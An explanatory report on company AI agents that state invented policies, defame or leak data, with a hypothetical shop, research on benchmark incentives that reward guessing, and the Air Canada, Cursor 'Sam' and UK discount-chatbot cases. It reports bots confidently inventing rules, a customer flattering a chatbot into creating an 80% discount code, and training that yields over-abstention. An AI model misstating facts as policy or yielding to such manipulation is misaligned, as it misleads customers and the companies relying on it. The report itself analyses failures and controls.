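# Invented policies, defamatory statements and internal data leaks by companies' AI agents

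## How a company's AI agent works and where it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to data and software, so it can look things up and take actions as well as reply. A language model is a program that writes text, using what it has learned from a vast body of text about which words tend to follow which. Companies use agents to answer customers, search internal files for employees, and handle routine business such as refunds.

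An agent can fail its company in what it tells people. An *invented policy* is a rule the company never adopted, or an untrue fact about the company, that an agent states as real. A *defamatory statement* is a false and damaging claim about a person or firm that reaches at least one person other than its subject, which lawyers call publication. An *internal leak* exposes information to people inside the same organisation who should not see it. The information can be accurate, as when an agent gives an employee's correct salary to the wrong colleague.

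Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that there is no agreed definition of an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control a sequence of steps. It makes sense to treat them here as the simplest form of agent, because a chatbot that only answers questions can invent a refund rule as easily as a system that also pays refunds.

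### One question, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an online shop sells headphones and uses an agent to answer customers on its website. A customer writes that she opened the box last week and dislikes the sound, and she asks whether she can return the headphones.

Before she typed anything, the model had received a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the shop wrote for it. These told it to be polite, deal only with orders and returns, rely on the shop's help pages, and start a return where the rules allowed one. A system prompt is ordinary text that makes some outputs more likely than others, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval in the surrounding software where they can, because a model may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt.

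The next step is *retrieval*. The model probably learned nothing about this shop's rules in training, so the software around it searches the shop's documents and gives the model the passages that best match the question. Here the search finds a help page that allows returns of unopened items within 30 days but doesn't mention opened ones.

An internal leak can begin at this step. The search can reach anything the shop has connected to it, subject to the permissions that set which files an account may open. Suppose the shop's employees use the same agent, and a warehouse worker asks why returns are running late. If the document store also holds personnel files, the search may return a note about a colleague's sick leave, and the model may repeat it accurately in its answer. IMDA's list of causes of data breaches includes agents disclosing sensitive data, with no attacker involved, because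 they fail to recognise it as sensitive.

The model now drafts an answer to the customer. A careful new employee who found nothing about opened boxes would ask a manager, but the model may write that customers can return opened headphones within 14 days for a 15% fee. The sentence is fluent and specific, and many shops have such a rule, but this shop does not, so the draft contains an invented policy. The model can also make a defamatory statement at this step. If the customer had asked whether the shop's repair partner was trustworthy, the model might have falsely written that the partner's owner had been convicted of fraud.

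At this point, some companies run a grounding check, which automatically tests whether the retrieved text supports each statement in the draft. This could catch the 14-day rule, but it would not catch a false answer copied from a help page that the shop forgot to update.

If the draft promises a return, the agent may also try to arrange one through a *tool call*, a request by the model to run a piece of software. The model produces a short structured text naming the tool, the order number and the amount, and the shop's payment system carries out the request. The result goes back to the model, which may call another tool. In OpenAI's software for building agents, the loop ends when the model produces a message with no further tool call, and the customer receives that message as the reply. Real systems do not always follow this sequence. Many run the search itself as a tool call, and many look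 up the customer's order before drafting anything.

Sending the reply also publishes any false claim the draft made about the repair partner, and it completes the leak if the reader is the warehouse worker.

A wrong reply and a wrong action need different repairs. If the agent only tells the customer about the 14-day rule, the shop can write to her and correct it, though she may already have relied on it. If the agent also refunds her, the shop has paid out money under a rule that does not exist. OpenAI separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, and IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent that can only read from a system from one that can write to it. An agent with action tools can also make a mistake without saying anything false, by calling the wrong tool or giving the right tool the wrong input.

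How easily a person can undo the action also matters. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-automation firm, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how feasible human review was. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval before correcting the links between business systems, and does not handle security changes. Answering a question about returns can do more harm than these criteria suggest, because the answer may create an expectation that the company then has to honour or refuse.

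### Why a model fills the gap

In the headphone case, the model should reply that it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models so often fail to do this, one in how they first learn and the other in how developers grade them afterwards. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. It learns spelling and grammar from patterns that recur across millions of documents. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no such pattern. Only one of 365 dates is right, and it can't be worked out from the person's name. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by relating a model's errors in writing to its errors in sorting valid statements from false ones. In the sorting problem, half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a statement is classed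 as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. The bound has two correction terms. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the second is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining tends to ensure.

Under this result, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate. A shop's rule on opened headphones is more like a birthday than like grammar. The model has read enough other shops' rules to write a plausible one, but it may never have read that shop's actual rule.

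That floor applies only to the model just after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to remove such errors, and a model can always avoid an error by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that these falsehoods are inevitable. On its account, they persist because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

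Let *p* be the probability that a guess is right. Under that marking a guess is worth *p* and silence is worth zero, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer costs no more than silence, guessing always pays. Now suppose that an error costs 3 points. The guess is worth

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

A guess that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain. At 80% the guess is worth 0.2 and the model should answer. The two options break even at 75%. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes an answer worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

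Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Penalizing errors can reverse how models rank. In a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but most companies would want GPT-5-mini on their help desk because it gives far fewer wrong answers. If each error deducts one point, o4-mini scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

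Retrieval helps when the documents contain the answer, because the agent no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. When the search doesn't find an answer, as with the opened headphones, Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always work either. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

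The argument is weakest in moving from benchmarks to behaviour. Benchmarks influence models through developers, who choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. But developers can penalise errors in their own training whatever public leaderboards reward. The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual marking, but not how much of any particular agent's guessing is due to benchmarks.

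### Whether training now rewards abstention

Research published in 2026 suggests that developers could train models to decline to answer, although the method is delicate. It uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and shifts the model towards those that score higher. Rewards that distinguish only right from wrong encourage models to guess rather than decline, according to *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a fix, a separate reward for "I don't know", and found that raising or lowering it directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

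A fixed reward for abstaining can also make a model abstain too often. In the experiments of *KARL* (2026), which included the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model mostly answered wrongly or abstained early in training. Training therefore favored abstaining, and the model settled into it before finding the correct answers it was capable of giving. A shop would have little use for an agent trained that way, since it would decline easy questions too.

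None of this shows what the largest developers reward in training, so the evidence on widely used models has to come from their behaviour. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below the zero they would have got by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

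The same experiment showed why a developer might hesitate to fix this. Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule stated, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score under a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. But it also cut the model's accuracy, usually the headline figure, from 71% to 61%.

Some benchmarks are now marked differently. AA-Omniscience, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 13. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reports that by spring 2026 Gemini 3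 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had reached 33, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 and GPT-5.5 at 20.

GPT-5.5 is the instructive case, because it also had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, 57%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale implies, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%. It knew more than its rivals and was worse at holding back, which for a company choosing a model to answer customers is a poor exchange. (Later scores are not comparable, since Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy in October 2026.)

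### Developer and deployer

The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the AI product. The *deployer* is the company that uses the system under its own name, like the headphone shop. Several other firms may be involved between them. IMDA describes a chain from model developers through platform, tool and application providers to the deployer and its users, and notes that one organisation can have more than one of these roles.

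A long chain of suppliers does not necessarily reduce the deployer's responsibility. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied it. Fines for breaking consumer protection law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. One of the CMA's examples, similar to the fictional shop, is an agent that handles refund requests but does not always take the company's extended returns policy into account. The CMA expects businesses to have someone with suitable experience review such exchanges regularly, and to correct the prompts or workflows quickly when they go wrong. The guidance covers only consumer law and does not address who is responsible for a defamatory sentence or a leak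 between colleagues.

The developer and the deployer can also fix different things. The developer's training largely determines how readily a model abstains from answering. The deployer writes the system prompt, maintains the documents, and chooses which files the agent can search and which tools it can call. The headphone shop cannot retrain the model, but it can add a line about opened boxes to its help page.

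## Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement refund

The best-known case of an invented policy is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on its website chatbot's account of the refund rules. The chatbot probably contained no language model, although commentators often treat the case as a ruling about AI.

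### The promise and the refusal

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the reply, which Moffatt saved as a screenshot, customers who need to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

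The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the site's "Bereavement travel" page. The policy on that page ruled out requests made after travel was complete.

Moffatt booked the flight out that day for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a flight home for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt also phoned the airline on 11 November and learned that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the fare afterwards.

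Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before the flight home, and exchanged emails with the airline during the winter. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline noted the fault so that it could update the chatbot, but it also pointed to the link in the chatbot's reply and did not pay the refund. It later argued that it had offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt denied accepting the coupon.

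### How the tribunal found negligence

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who decided the case on written submissions, interpreted the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. This tort, a civil wrong that does not require a broken contract, covers losses from a careless false statement. The claimant has to prove five elements.

| Element | What Rivers found |
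|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a service provider dealing with a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The reply contradicted the airline's own page, and the airline had admitted the "misleading words" |
| It made the statement negligently | It did not take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
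| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

The finding on negligence is the least well supported. Reasonable care does not require guaranteed accuracy, so a wrong answer alone does not prove carelessness. Rivers had little other evidence because the airline supplied no information about how it had built or checked the chatbot. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman suggests that Air Canada could have described the chatbot's training and testing and argued that the answer was inaccurate but not negligent. He expects this issue to be examined closely in future cases.

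Air Canada argued instead that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". This was his interpretation of the airline's argument, though many accounts attribute the separate-entity theory to the airline itself. He held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there, whether it appears on a static page or in a chat window.

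Courts had reached similar results long before chatbots. Sookman cites a 1972 American case in which a federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had produced. The court reasoned that a computer follows its programmers' directions, so its mistakes are theirs. That reasoning fits a language model poorly, because nobody wrote or foresaw the particular sentence the model produced. Rivers's reasoning applies more easily because it depends on whose website the chatbot serves, not on how it composes its answers. A German court in Hamm likewise attributed a chatbot's statements to the clinic that used it.

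The airline's better argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its site against another. The airline had a point, since the link was in the same message, on the very words Moffatt had asked about, and the two flights cost more than $1,600. But people use a chatbot largely to avoid reading the policy page, and this answer gave them no reason to doubt it. Kirsten Thompson, a lawyer at Dentons, concludes that linking to the real policy does not make up for an inaccurate summary.

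### The award

To put Moffatt in the same position as if there had been no misrepresentation, Rivers awarded the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. The airline filed no evidence of that fare, so he accepted the $380 Moffatt had heard on the telephone. With taxes and fixed charges added, both flights would have cost $979.48, which left damages of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 raised the total to $812.02.

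The damages calculation contains two errors. The fares of $794.98 and $845.38 add up to $1,640.36, which is $10 more than the figure Rivers used. His discounted cost for the flight out is also $10 too high, since $380, $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax add up to $464.23, not $474.23. By his own method, the damages should have been $670.88, so Moffatt received $20 too little. Rivers also reduced Moffatt's estimate of the loss from $880.36 to $870.36, although Moffatt had added the fares correctly.

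Apart from those slips, Moffatt received what the refund would have been worth if Air Canada had adopted the policy its chatbot described.

### How far the ruling reaches

Rivers noted that the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so any claim that a language model hallucinated the answer is an inference. That inference is probably wrong. The exchange took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. More likely, a person wrote the answer as part of a script and got the rule wrong, or the rule changed and nobody updated the script.

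Sookman concluded from the spokesperson's statement that the ruling only affirms old law about programmed computers and offers no insight into AI chatbots. That seems too strong on whether a chatbot's statements count as the company's, because a company is responsible for its website whatever software it uses. The conclusion is fairer for the other elements of the claim. As Sookman told National Magazine, a customer who knows that an AI system is answering, and that such systems make mistakes, may find it harder to show reasonable reliance. A company might also point to a disclaimer in its website terms, which Air Canada apparently did not do.

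Air Canada did not name a supplier, so Rivers did not have to divide responsibility between developer and deployer. Meghan Bridges, a litigator interviewed by National Magazine, thinks the main open question is whether a developer owes a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract. Thompson compares the likely dispute to an employer suing a staffing agency over a bad temp, where the employer blames the agency and the agency blames the employer's training. A deployer may have a stronger claim under its contract with the supplier. Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* notes that deployers will sometimes be able to recover the cost of such claims from the supplier.

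The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and its decisions do not bind other courts. An employee represented the airline in the case. The legal scholar Paul Daly, writing to a mailing list of law academics, called the ruling "a low-level decision" in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed".

Air Canada relied on terms in its Domestic Tariff, part of its contract with passengers, but described them without submitting them as evidence. Rivers held that a sophisticated litigant should know better and that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. The case therefore does not settle whether a clearly written contract could defeat a claim like Moffatt's.

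Lawyers appear to cite the ruling far more than courts do. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) expect that South African judges may adopt its reasoning, but they report no South African case that has tested it on a chatbot. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, took a similar position in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce considers a company more likely to be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Air Canada would easily meet that description. The taskforce's statement is not binding either, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out.

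### The 80% discount

In a British case, the customer's reliance on the chatbot is much harder to defend. In February 2026 a small-business owner asked for help on a Reddit legal advice forum. The shop's chatbot answered questions overnight, and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that it could also register orders. The owner said one customer spent an hour with it. The customer got it to demonstrate its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

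The shop's checkout did not accept the code, but the customer still paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue. All of this comes from the owner's anonymous posts, and no court ruling has been reported.

A claim for negligent misrepresentation, like Moffatt's, would not help this customer much. Damages would compensate for a loss, and a customer whose deposit was refunded has lost very little. To get the goods at 80% off, the customer would have to show that the chatbot had bound the shop to a contract. The taskforce's draft statement is little help on this because it doesn't cover contract formation, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

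One way to approach the question is through the law on agents, meaning people who act for someone else. *Actual authority* is the power a company gives its agent. *Apparent authority* is the power the company's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the agent has. A shop can be bound by a manager's promise even if it had privately told the manager not to make one, because it put the manager in a position where customers would expect such promises to count. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that courts should apply the same idea to chatbots, because the company gives the chatbot its branding and an official role, and customers cannot tell which of the chatbot's promises the company has authorised. For the same reason, Hinojosa would give no effect to boilerplate disclaimers.

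However, apparent authority has to come from the company, and an agent cannot create it by claiming to have it. Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to explain its rules, and Moffatt asked it about a rule. The British shop's chatbot answered questions and took down orders. Customers could reasonably trust it on delivery times, as they would trust a shop assistant, but few would expect a shop assistant to take 80% off a large order after an hour of flattery. Even Hinojosa, who wants businesses to honor their chatbots' promises, thinks this customer's conduct makes the case easier to resolve.

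It is also unclear whether software can be an agent in this sense. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China held in January 2026 that it cannot. A user surnamed Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and Sixth Tone reported that the system fabricated a campus and promised compensation if it was wrong. The law firm Gowling WLG put the promised sum at ¥100,000. The court dismissed Liang's claim, partly because an AI system cannot itself make a legally binding promise and the developer had not authorised this one to make promises on its behalf. Neither the court nor Rivers treated the software as a legal person, yet Liang lost and Moffatt won. The defendants were in different positions, as Air Canada had deployed a chatbot to explain its own rules to its own customers, while Liang sued a developer over an answer about another institution's campus.

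Even where a chatbot has apparent authority, a customer can't take advantage of an obvious mistake. In English contract law, a buyer who knows that the seller mistook the terms of an offer can't hold the seller to it. In the standard example, *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. There were about three skins to the pound, so the price was roughly a third of what they intended, and the court held that the buyer must have realised it was a mistake.

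An 80% discount is not necessarily an obvious mistake, because shops do hold clearance sales. But this customer spent an hour pushing the figure up, and the checkout refused the code. Both facts suggest that the customer knew the shop had not agreed. A customer who asked once whether any discounts were available, received a code for 15% off, and saw the checkout accept it would have a strong case, even if the chatbot had no permission to offer anything. Moffatt's position was similar, since a 90-day window for bereavement refunds would not seem absurd to a customer.

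In Toronto, Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell a BMW back to the dealership that had sold it to him, and a texting assistant called "Quinn" offered $27,162.79. The Drive reported that Giacomelli did not know Quinn was a chatbot, and that the offer was exactly what he still owed on the car. He asked for more, and a salesperson then withdrew the offer as an error and proposed $20,000. UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, a comment from a car dealers' association, argues that no contract existed, because a counter-offer rejects the original offer. After bad publicity, the dealership paid the chatbot's price anyway. It valued its reputation more than its stronger legal position, and Air Canada might have made the same choice over a refund of a few hundred dollars.

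### One policy text

Air Canada had put versions of its bereavement rule on a web page and in a chatbot, and it also claimed support from a tariff. The obvious control is to keep one authoritative text, maintained by a named person, and have both the page and the chatbot draw on it. A scripted chatbot would insert the current paragraph into its reply. An AI agent would retrieve it and show it word for word, with any summary alongside. When the rule changed, the company would edit only that text.

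If a badly written or outdated script caused Moffatt's trouble, this would very probably have prevented it, because the correct rule was already on the website. It would also have given the airline evidence to file. A company that can produce its policy text, the history of its edits and its tests of the chatbot can credibly argue that it took reasonable care.

The control is less complete for a language model, which can misstate a passage even when given the text. Showing customers the original wording lets them catch some of these errors, and a grounding check works better when it compares the draft with one text than with several that disagree. Neither measure helps when the policy doesn't cover the question, as with the hypothetical shop's opened headphones, so the agent also needs an instruction to pass such questions to a person. If the single text is wrong, every customer gets the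 same wrong answer, but the company has only one place to correct it.

It would not have stopped the 80% discount, because the customer was not asking about a policy. The useful control in that case is to stop the model from setting the discount. Gorgias, which sells customer-service software to online shops, has the shop set the percentage for every code its assistant creates, so flattery cannot raise it. Each code works once and expires after 72 hours, and the assistant offers at most one created code per conversation. The British shop's checkout had already protected it from the fake code, but the shop had no check on the chatbot's messages. A simple check would have been enough. Software can compare any discount code in a reply with the shop's list of valid codes and block the message if the code is not there.

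## Cursor's support bot and the one-device rule

In April 2025 the support bot for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, told a customer that each subscription covered a single device. The company had no such rule. The customer had run into a software fault, which the bot explained as a policy. Cursor had no written rule for the bot to contradict, unlike Air Canada, whose chatbot had contradicted a page on the airline's website.

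### From a logout to a public apology

Cursor's customers are programmers, and many of them use one computer at work and another at home. Some found that logging in on one machine logged them out of the other. On the company's forum, a user in the thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* wrote that this had never happened before and had started about a week earlier. Others replied that they had the same problem.

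One customer wrote to support and received an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, it said that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the reply also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email did not make clear that Sam was an AI system.

The customer described the exchange on Reddit, and the story spread to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Several people said they were cancelling. One said they ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. The company took three hours to respond on Reddit, according to *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025). "We have no such policy", wrote Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor. He said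 customers could use several machines, blamed "a front-line AI support bot" for the answer, and apologised for the confusion. The company later refunded affected users and began labelling its AI-generated support replies, eWeek reports.

The number of customers who left is unknown. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, says only that the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations. Angry Reddit posts announcing cancellations are a poor measure, because some people who write them stay and others leave without posting. The episode clearly did not stop Anysphere's growth. Goldman put its valuation in funding talks that April at nearly $10 billion, and Fortune (2025) reported a $29.3 billion valuation later the same year. But growth that fast could hide many lost subscriptions.

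### What caused the logouts

Truell wrote that the company had recently changed its software to make login sessions more secure and was investigating whether the change had logged some users out by mistake. eWeek reports that he later confirmed the security update was the cause and that the company fixed the problem.

In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, one forum user reported that a single login had opened more than ten sessions and logged out a second device. Another found that the fault appeared in version 0.48.9 and went away when they returned to version 0.48.7. These are customers' diagnoses, but they fit the company's account.

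A complaint in the *Auto logout frequently* thread also counts against Sam's explanation. A user wrote that two Cursor windows on the same computer could not both stay logged in, which a limit of one device per subscription would not cause. A reply written on the company's behalf in the same thread gave the answer Sam's customer needed, attributing the logouts to changes with "unintended side effects" and promising a fix within about 24 hours.

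### A limit that nobody had written down

Truell was right that Cursor had no one-device rule, but the company did have informal limits, which replies on its forum described differently. One customer, who planned to switch between a desktop and a laptop, was told in *Can I use one Pro account across multiple computers?* that there were "no restrictions". Replies in *2nd Computer on PRO license?* put the maximum at three devices and warned that the company might treat simultaneous use as abuse. A customer there asked for the limit to be stated plainly on the pricing page and was told that it was probably not "explicitly written anywhere" because it might change. A reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* allowed two or three devices but said that simultaneous use "isn't currently working". The customer with ten machines might have had trouble even without Sam's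 rule.

Customers had been asking for some time whether they could use Cursor on more than one computer. In January 2025, *I have purchased the Pro version, can I use my home computer* (Rie, 2025) already pointed people to an earlier answer. One thread on the subject, last active in August 2024, has more than 8,700 views.

This leaves two plausible explanations for Sam's reply. The model may have found nothing relevant and guessed, as models tend to do when training has rewarded guessing. A one-device rule would be an easy guess because many software licences limit the number of devices. Or the bot may have had access to answers like those on the forum, and turned "one machine at a time" into "one device per subscription". Truell's posts don't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the reply distorted a real limit, but the "core security feature" was still invented, since the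 forum replies justified the limit as a way to stop people sharing accounts.

The difference affects which controls would have worked. A grounding check should have flagged the whole reply as unsupported if the bot had no relevant text, but a lenient check might have passed it if the bot had the forum answers, because the reply's wording was so close to theirs.

A single authoritative text, the obvious remedy for Air Canada, would have only partly helped Cursor. If Anysphere had published a device limit, Sam could have quoted it correctly. But the customer wanted to know why the logouts had started, and that information would not have been on a policy page. Even an accurate quotation would have misled the customer if Sam had offered it as the reason. Anysphere needed to give Sam either current information about faults, such as a list of known problems that engineers update, or an instruction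 not to guess at causes.

Sam's answer also made the fault harder to find. Customers who suspect a bug usually report it and wait for a fix. If support tells them the behaviour is a security feature, they have no reason to send more details and may cancel their subscriptions. The company's records may also show the ticket as answered.

### Labelling the reply

Much of the complaint was that Cursor had not labeled its support bot as a bot. Goldman quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, who blamed the "viral hot mess" on Cursor's failure to tell users that its support "person" was a bot. Had there been a label, the customer might have asked for confirmation before posting.

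The European Union now legally requires such a notice. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The article's first paragraph places the duty on the providers (roughly, the developers) of AI systems that interact directly with people. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines cover AI agents and require a clear notice no later than the first interaction. Another firm, Sidley, notes an exemption for cases where it is already obvious that the user is dealing with AI. An email signed "Sam" would be unlikely to qualify. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, writes Komsitsky (2026), although CMS notes that the guidelines themselves are not binding.

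When a company buys a finished support bot, this duty may fall mainly on its supplier. Anysphere would probably have had to comply itself, because the AI Incident Database lists it as both developer and deployer of Sam. The guidelines exclude automation that is not AI, so a purely scripted chatbot, as Air Canada's probably was, may not need a notice.

California's rules are narrower. The state's general bot law, summarised in LegiList's *AB 410*, prohibits using an undisclosed bot with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only where the purpose is to deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An email about logouts would probably fall outside it. A bill to amend that law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025. The state's companion chatbot law, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers AI systems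 that simulate human-like relationships, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), which an ordinary support bot does not do.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026) on 28 September 2026. It bars large private businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, according to a CalMatters summary. The legislature did not pass it as an urgency measure, so under the state's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, a support bot like Sam must be labelled as AI in the EU but probably not in California.

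Because the label appears on every automated reply, it cannot help a customer tell which ones are wrong. A warning is most useful to someone who can check the answer elsewhere. Moffatt could have followed the link to Air Canada's policy, but Cursor's customer would have found only a few forum replies that disagreed with one another.

The label may protect the company more than the customer, if Sookman is right that it makes reasonable reliance harder to show. A company could then improve its legal position by labeling its bot, without making the bot more accurate.

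### Passing the question to a person

Sam could have replied that it did not know why the logouts were happening and that staff would look into them. An instruction in the system prompt would not guarantee this, but the surrounding software can enforce it more reliably by running a grounding check on each claim about company policy or the cause of a fault. If a claim fails the check, the software holds back the draft, sends the customer a short acknowledgement, and puts the question in a staff queue.

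Under such a rule, Sam could still have explained how to change a password, but it could have described the logouts as a security feature only if an approved document did. The approved documents should exclude old forum replies, because otherwise the bot could find support for several incompatible limits.

Repeated contact is another good reason to hand a customer over to a person. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of the startup Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that she had hit a persistent error in Cursor and that support had sent her the same canned reply several times. She thought the reply was probably AI-generated, and she stopped using the product. Her problem was unrelated to the one-device rule, but a limit of one or two automated replies per problem would have brought her to a person sooner.

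The support worker also has to be able to find out the answer, because a person who guesses is no better than a bot that guesses. On Cursor's forum, replies written on the company's behalf have differed about device limits. For an unexplained fault, support workers need a way to reach the engineers who know what changed in the latest release.

Handing tickets to people takes staff time, which companies use support bots to save. If the hand-over rule is too strict, most tickets end up with people, and if it is too loose, the bot goes on guessing. Legiplex describes a version of California's Assembly Bill 1609 that would have required large businesses to provide human support as well as disclosure.

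Anysphere kept using automated support. That December, Truell said an AI system was handling 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). The figure does not show how many of the answers were right, and employees can ask a colleague about a suspicious answer more easily than customers can.

### Watching for a new symptom

A support bot handles each ticket separately, so it can treat the fiftieth report of a new fault the same way as the first. Software that counts tickets by symptom can detect that many users are reporting the same problem.

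Suppose a support desk normally averages two tickets a day about unexpected logouts, each arriving independently. The chance of exactly *k* tickets in a day is then e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!, the Poisson formula for events with a steady average rate. The chance of eight or more is about 0.0011, so an alarm set at eight would go off by luck roughly once in 900 days. A desk that tracked 100 such symptoms would get a false alarm about every nine days, which is tolerable if an engineer can dismiss one quickly.

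The count has to use the customers' descriptions of the problem. If it relies on the bot's own classification, a bot that has invented a one-device rule may file every logout as a policy question, and the fault will not appear in the figures. Counting similar replies is also unreliable, because the bot might have given the next customer a different reason for the same logout. eWeek quotes Marcus Merrell of the testing firm Sauce Labs, who named inconsistent output and hallucination as Sam's two problems.

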